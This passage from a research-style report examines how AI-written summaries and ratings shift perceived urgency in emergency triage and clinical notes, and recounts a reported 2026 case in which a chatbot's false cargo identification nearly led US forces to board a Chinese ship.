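Their other results fit that explanation less well. By the end of the conversation, the missing complaint had lowered the models' agreement scores by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three of the six, including Claude and GPT-5.5, the drop could have been due to chance. With the complaint moved to the end, scores returned to normal once the models had read everything. So the complaint's position had no lasting effect on agreement, whereas in the belief-adjustment model the position of evidence changes its weight. The models could also usually work out the complaint from the rest of the conversation. It seems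 at least as likely that they reached the same rough rating from whichever part they read.

The later turns did shift the models' probabilities, but away from the correct level. For the four open models, Srirag and colleagues calculated the surprisal of the correct level, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. Lower is better, and a model that gave each of the five levels a 20 percent chance would score 1.61. On the simulated conversations, the best of the four, Qwen 3.5 9B, went from 2.22 after four turns to 2.96 at the end, which corresponds to p falling from about 11 to 5 percent. All four scored worse than the 1.61 baseline, and the gap widened as the conversations went on.

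The models could find warning signs but did not use them to give better ratings. When asked to list warning signs in the turns after the complaint, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 in level 1 conversations and 1.8 in level 5 conversations.

Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations in the same stages and decided at each one whether to commit to a level or wait. They tended to wait for the later stages, and scored 0.89 to 0.94. Under the same rules, most models committed after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, and the best model scored 0.30. Making the models wait would probably not have helped much, since reading more of a conversation did not improve their ratings. The clinicians' scores are probably higher than they would be in a real department, because the simulators started from cases with known levels and no one had to decide under pressure, but they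 do show that the conversations contained the information needed to choose a level.

Turning on the models' reasoning modes, asking them to plan first, and taking a majority vote of five answers mostly made the ratings worse. The six models agreed with one another (at about 0.7) far more than with the correct levels, so an audit of their disagreements, like Lee and colleagues', would miss many of these errors.

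The first column of the table may be the most useful result for summaries. Every model rated urgency better from a completed triage record, which is a nurse's condensed account of the patient, than from the whole conversation. This favors good compression, but a nurse decides what to record while she is judging the patient's urgency, so the record may already reflect her judgment.

### Answer formats and accumulating evidence

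A model can appear to misjudge urgency partly because of how it has to answer. In an earlier benchmark, a model choosing among lettered options rated 51.6 percent of emergencies too low. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 60 cases from that benchmark, reconstructed for an earlier replication. The possible answers were monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. The models either picked a letter or answered in their own words, and the patient descriptions were the same in both formats.

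The effect of the format depended on the model. On cases written as a patient would describe them, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 81.7 to 71.7 percent. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. In the team's earlier work on an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right answer 0 to 24 percent of the time when they had to pick a letter, and every time in free text. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter.

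Most of the differences were one step on the scale, but one step separates "within 24 to 48 hours" from "go to the emergency department". Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity while the models read the case. The classifiers could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly under both formats, but the signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. Similarly, Srirag and colleagues found that models can identify the evidence and still give a poor rating.

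Some free-text answers gave no single triage level. One told the patient to go to the emergency department if their blood pressure was above 180/120, to a clinic the same day if it was between 140 and 180, and to a doctor within two weeks otherwise. A scheme with four letters cannot represent this answer, though the answer gives the reader the thresholds they need.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tracked how models' beliefs change as evidence arrives one piece at a time. In their simplest test, a model is shown flips of a coin that may be biased and predicts the next one. With no initial idea of the bias, the correct chance of heads is (1 + heads so far)/(2 + flips so far), so six heads in eight flips gives 7/10, or 0.7. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

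Samanta and colleagues then revealed 100 medical cases symptom by symptom and asked models to choose one of four levels: emergency, urgent, observation or routine. As in the ESI study, the average error stayed about the same as the symptoms accumulated, but the kind of error differed. The models in the ESI study had bunched their ratings near the middle. In the newer test, when patients reported accurately, the models recognized emergencies reliably but rated 54 to 95 percent of "urgent" cases wrongly, often as emergencies, and the larger models often moved "observation" cases down to "routine". The scales, cases and models differ between the studies (Samanta and colleagues used seven older open models), so a hospital cannot apply a correction from one study to its own system.

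Some simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. Halfway through, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the correct description of a patient's manner, but they did not reliably account for that manner when rating urgency. Telling a model its own guess about the patient's manner helped in several cases. A summary that turns "worst pain ever" into "severe pain" removes the words that would let a later reader guess the patient's manner.

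### Doubtful diagnoses in the record

Hospitals increasingly use models to write notes as well as to read them, so one model can use another's overstatement as evidence. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) examined two ways this could happen, using the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models.

The first is note bloat, the accumulation of repetitive text in a patient's record. The researchers added model-written summaries of earlier notes to the record and had another model write up the patient's stay. For comparison, they padded the same record to the same length with copied human notes or standard filler text. When the added text made up half the record, an AI judge rated the write-ups 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, with AI summaries than with random copied passages or filler. That difference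 is only about half the variation between two runs of the same model. When a model merely reworded the copied notes, the write-ups did not get noticeably worse, which suggests that the summaries' content caused the harm, not their style.

In "diagnostic overcall," a model documents a possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. For example, a physician might note that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, mentioning it only because the patient keeps asking, and a model might then list recurrence as a possibility under consideration. To test how such entries spread, Liu and colleagues added a hedged diagnosis to one passage in each record and checked whether it appeared in the next model's write-up.

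In its write-ups, the main model repeated 24.6 percent of the added diagnoses that commonly accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1 percent of those that do not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 percent and from 2.5 to 23.9 percent, respectively. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records also repeated the most added diagnoses.

Almost all of these diagnoses were still "possible" in the write-up, and at most 0.6 percent had become confirmed. Liu and colleagues had told the models to preserve hedges, which may explain why so few hedges were lost here, while many were lost from the radiology sentences and hospital notes discussed earlier. Still, a physician co-author who reviewed 24 pairs of write-ups judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be real overcalls. Seven of the 14 had spread, and he thought five of those seven would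 probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, listing a diagnosis as "possible" can be enough to put it over the testing threshold.

The write-up in such a case is faithful to its source, so comparing the two reveals no error. Standard quality measures did not detectably change either. The researchers planted these entries themselves, so the experiment does not show how often hospital software produces them.

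### Physicians who reconsidered a chest pain

The evidence so far concerns what models write and rate. The best available trial of whether physicians change an urgency decision after reading a model's text tested advice rather than summaries. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor playing a patient. The patient, who was retired and overweight, had felt unusually tired and short of breath after a walk, recovered within minutes and didn't think it was serious.

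The physicians chose among four plans, which differ mainly in how fast they act.

| Plan | Physicians choosing it first |
|---|---|
| Daily low-dose aspirin, return in one week | 26% |
| Daily low-dose aspirin, urgent stress test within 2–3 days | 62% |
| Full-dose aspirin, emergency department now | 12% |
| Full-dose aspirin, immediate cardiac catheterization | 0% |

The third plan was the correct one under the evidence-based guidelines, so 88 percent of the physicians chose a plan that was too slow. Some said that the patient's recovery had reassured them. All the physicians then read a recommendation that GPT-4 had written in advance, and they could change their answers. Across four questions about the case, average scores rose from 47 to 65 percent for physicians who saw a white man and from 63 to 80 percent for those who saw a Black woman. Many of the gains came on the question above.

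Goh and colleagues were also looking for bias, so they randomized which actor each physician saw. Because every physician received AI advice, the trial had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers simply by thinking again. GPT-4 could not view the heart tracing, and the researchers gave it a written description that named the abnormality. That was an advantage, because some physicians seem to have overlooked the subtle change in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the patient's risk score was moderate with or without the finding. Still, a physician who had missed the finding would have reason to feel more urgency after reading about it, so an accurate summary could improve a decision.

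The good result also depended on what GPT-4 recommended. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, a newer version sometimes recommended the stress test within two to three days, which most physicians had already chosen. The trial shows that physicians will revise how quickly they act after reading a model's text, but it does not measure how much a summary without a recommendation would affect that timing.

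### Favorable evidence

Physicians who compare summaries written by models and by colleagues often prefer the models'. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) studied the "one-liner", the sentence that opens an emergency physician's note on a patient. GPT-4o wrote one for each of 99 visits, using the patient's complaint and notes from an earlier hospital stay. Twenty-one emergency physicians rated these beside the original physicians' versions without knowing which was which.

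On a scale of 1 to 5, the model's sentence scored higher than the physician's for accuracy (4.18 vs. 3.40), completeness (3.69 vs. 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 vs. 3.21). The reviewers preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. A separate comparison of full discharge summaries at the same university found that the model's and physicians' summaries were about equal in quality.

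Golchini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the model. The original physicians had seen and spoken to their patients, but reviewers checked both sentences against the notes that the model had used. Anything a physician had learned only at the bedside could therefore look unsupported. The researchers consider their figures upper limits on the model's advantage.

There is also some evidence that summaries save time. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians took 9.45 minutes on average with both the record and a model's summary, and 10.30 with the record alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of their answers finished faster, and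 answers taken from the summary were about as accurate (88.0 percent) as those taken from the record (86.4 percent). But they may have used the summary most when it happened to contain an easy answer, so the link with speed is weaker evidence than a difference between the two conditions would have been. The questions asked for facts about the patient's history, not for a decision.

Results from hospital use are mixed. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used AI text in 57 percent of their final notes across 384 discharges. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that omissions in the summaries were identifiable on review and "did not alter immediate management decisions". In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, residents edited AI drafts less than physicians' drafts, although senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts.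 Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* attributes the concern about automation bias to people's tendency to trust polished text. Physician review seems to protect patients more when physicians read carefully.

### Why quality ratings miss a change in urgency

One reviewer in Golchini and colleagues' study preferred a physician's sentence because it "would prompt me to see the patient sooner since it mentioned unstable vitals". The model had no current vital signs to mention because it had only the complaint and notes from an earlier stay. In the results, this difference in urgency was counted as one of 99 preferences and a few points on three scales.

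Averages can hide such cases. If five of 100 summaries omit the one fact that makes the patient urgent, and reviewers deduct two points for completeness each time, the average falls by only 0.1, less than a quarter of the model's lead on that scale. The scales also do not separate errors that overstate urgency from errors that understate it. Golchini and colleagues saw early versions of their system present a long-standing condition as new, which could cause needless alarm, and attach an old test result to the current visit, which could falsely reassure. Adding examples to the prompt reduced both errors but did not eliminate them.

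Reviewers may not notice an omission. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries alongside the source documents and highlighted important sentences that the summaries left out. On their own, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions. A physician at work usually has less time and may read only the summary.

A summary can also score well for accuracy and still omit what a decision requires. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) shortened admission notes by different amounts and trained models to identify heart failure from each version. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.94 with full notes averaging 412 words, 0.93 with 262-word summaries and 0.90 with 87-word summaries. Most of the information survived heavy compression. But the shortest summaries, which scored highest for factual accuracy, perhaps because shorter texts have less room for error, were the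 least useful for identifying heart failure.

Researchers could use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to test directly whether summaries shift perceived urgency. Some nurses would assign a level from the full record and others from a summary of it, and the researchers would count how often patients moved between levels 2 and 3, and in which direction. A second rating of the full record would serve as the baseline, as in Lee and colleagues' test on company filings. Neither Golchini and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues asked physicians to assign an ESI level.

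## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Military officers often have to make decisions about ships and people they cannot see, using reports from strangers, whereas a triage nurse who reads a misleading summary usually sees the patient as well.

CNN first reported the incident on September 18. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the US military planned to intercept it. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, had produced it with the help of AI,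 and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

### What people told CNN

The story comes from anonymous accounts, and some details are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage where CNN attributes them.

| Detail | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four people |
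| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |

CNN's sentence about the chatbot's mistake gives no such count. CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the public evidence that the report was entirely false is one person's description and the officials' decision to stop. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not say where the ship was headed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer questions about the story.

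Other outlets changed some of these details within two days as they condensed CNN's article. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the descriptions of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four people. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's account the analyst wrote it. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says "CNN's sources" called the report "entirely false", though only one person did. None of these changes alters the main story, but the first and third make thinly supported details look better supported than they are.

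### A false identification in a standard format

Ynet gives the fullest account of how the analyst made the report:

1. The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii.
2. The analyst entered it into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
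3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

The main failure was a false statement about the cargo, made in the second step. When a model changes "may" to "is" in a radiology report, a reader can correct the error by checking the source. In this case, better wording would have helped only by making readers doubt the claim, because even a fully hedged report would have named the wrong cargo.

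Nobody has explained publicly how the chatbot went wrong. It could have misread an entry in the manifest, connected an ordinary item to an unrelated intercept, or mixed up the records of two ships. Each error would need a different fix. CNN could not determine whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, though a former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

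The third step is closer to summarization. Officers are used to treating standard intelligence reports as reliable, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. If officers had read the same conclusion in a chat window, they would have known where it came from. The reformatting removed that cue, much as summaries of rambling medical videos removed the signs that had helped a classifier spot misinformation.

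The mix of open sources and classified signals intelligence may also have made the claim look better supported than it was, because a reader could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation. Two intelligence officers who reach the same conclusion from different evidence give some protection against each other's mistakes, but when one chatbot reads both kinds of evidence, a single misreading can affect the whole judgment.

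The last cause was that the report circulated before anyone caught the error. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### How certain the report sounded

CNN's opening lines state without a hedge that the ship was transporting the components. But those are the journalists' words, and a journalist condensing a report can drop a "probably" as easily as a model can. The published accounts do not quote the report or say whether the analyst used one of the probability terms in Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, or stated a level of analytic confidence.

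The case therefore can't show that confident wording caused the near miss. The response suggests officials took the claim seriously, but they might have prepared in the same way after reading that the ship was "likely" carrying nuclear parts or, because the claim was so serious, even "possibly" carrying them.

It is also unclear whether the report disclosed the use of AI. Officials learned of it only when they "dug deeper", as CNN put it, which suggests that the report did not say so prominently, though it could have included a note that nobody read. We also don't know whether the officials looked into the report because a procedure required it or because someone had doubts. It would be more reassuring if a required check had worked, even late, than if the discovery had depended on one officer's hunch.

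### When a doubtful claim is enough to act on

The rule for acting now or waiting shows why leaving out the information about the chatbot could matter more than leaving out a hedge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that boarding the ship does 10 units of harm whatever it is carrying, mostly because of the risk of a clash with China, and that letting real nuclear parts through does 100. If the ship will reach port before anyone can check the report, waiting means losing the chance to board, and the threshold for acting is a probability of 10/100, or 0.1, that the parts are real.

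At that threshold, an official should board the ship whether the report describes the cargo as "likely" or "possibly" nuclear, as long as she takes "possibly" to mean more than 10 percent. Even an official who gave the report a one in five chance of being right would have reason to act. Hedges that would change a decision at a threshold of 0.5 make no difference here.

Learning that an unchecked chatbot had identified the cargo could change the official's decision, because it could bring the probability that the ship is carrying nuclear parts below 0.1. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 ships carry such parts. The chatbot correctly flags 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or about 100 ships. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged ships, about 8 percent, are carrying nuclear parts, although the chatbot classifies about 99 percent of all ships correctly. The official should not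 board on that evidence alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of ships that carry nuclear parts. If that share were 20 in 10,000, about 15 percent of the flagged ships would be real cases, and boarding would be reasonable again. The share may well be higher among Chinese ships in the Middle East during a war with Iran than among ships in general. Disclosure would not necessarily have stopped the operation, but it would have shown officials which number they needed to find out.

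The time available matters as much as the stakes. If the ship is days from port and someone can check the manifest in an hour, the harm from waiting might be only 1 unit. The threshold for boarding at once is then 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91, so more than about 9% doubt is a reason to check first. Because CNN did not report the ship's destination, outsiders cannot tell how much time officials had. The officials examined the report before the operation, so there was evidently time for at least one useful check.

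Sending up aircraft while someone checked the report would have been defensible, since it would have kept the option of boarding open while risking much less than boarding. Ideally the check would start when the report arrived. An error not marked as unchecked does the most harm when the stakes are high and the window is short, because readers may act on it even if they half disbelieve it, and have little time to discover the mistake.

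### What a disclosure would need to include

A line reading "produced with the help of AI" would be a weak safeguard. The analyst used AI both to decide what the cargo was and to lay out the text, and the label would not distinguish between these uses. If most analysts use AI for drafting, most reports will carry the label, and readers will learn to ignore it. The experiment with videos of a road accident also gives little reason to expect a label to help, because people who thought an AI had written a misleading summary misremembered the road sign about as often as those who thought a human transcriber had written it.

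A more useful disclosure would appear beside the claim that needs it, for example: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and intercepted messages. No analyst has checked this against the manifest." Readers would then know what to verify and where to look. They could also separate doubt about the chatbot's reading from doubt about the intelligence itself, just as the duty manager needed to know whether a "probably" came from the model or the engineer.

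The extra work is small for one report but could be large for an office that produces hundreds. Analysts under pressure would have an incentive to write that they had checked when they had only glanced. A required quotation from the manifest entry that supports the claim would be harder to fake, and would let a reader with no knowledge of AI notice if the entry didn't match the claim.

### AI in military and intelligence work

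The analyst's use of a chatbot was in line with official policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, the strategy ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and includes a separate initiative to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Three million civilian and military personnel would get access to leading models at all classification levels, according to a memo announcing the strategy.

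The Pentagon adopted AI quickly. By June, 1.5 million of its workers were using its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and officials have used it to write reports for Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). In August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the tools approved for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

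Intelligence agencies were interested in using AI to judge urgency before this expansion. Fortune (2024) describes a use in which software alerts analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. Because the details are classified, analysts can learn from the alert only that they need to come in and look at something. The alert can be wrong about urgency, but analysts have to open the source before doing anything else. The report about the ship, by contrast, contained a complete claim that readers could act on without seeing the manifest.

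### The case for speed

Officials argue that AI helps commanders decide faster which targets to strike and which forces to move, and that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that uses the technology well. Another reason to use AI is the volume of material. Rhombus Power, which sells predictive tools for national security, told Fortune that its system drew on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, more than any team of analysts could read.

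Adversaries already use these tools. Schuler recounts that Anthropic disrupted an actor linked to Iran that had used Claude to help build software for tracking American naval positions from public information. A navy that took a day to analyze what its opponent could analyze in minutes would be at a disadvantage.

Speed can also make decisions safer. If a chatbot reads a manifest in one minute instead of the six hours an analyst might need, nearly six hours are left to check the result. The benefit disappears if commanders act sooner instead. One person told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," according to *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026). Another complained that there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Humans were involved at every stage of the ship case, including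 the analyst who circulated the error and the officials who caught it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him in an article about how the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one was a school. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A shortage of specialists makes AI more attractive and leaves fewer people able to catch its mistakes.

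Chinese analysts drew similar lessons. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that AI's advantages become risks when speed comes before verification. He called for the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from escalating into security crises, without sharing models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended checking information against several sources. A state newspaper has an interest in publicizing an American mistake, but the advice is sound as long as the same chatbot has not processed all the sources.

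Similarly, the military's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for exercising judgment over them. Training people to apply such principles has taken longer than giving them the tools. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the board responsible for defense intelligence training was still working on AI requirements that a top official called "very basic".
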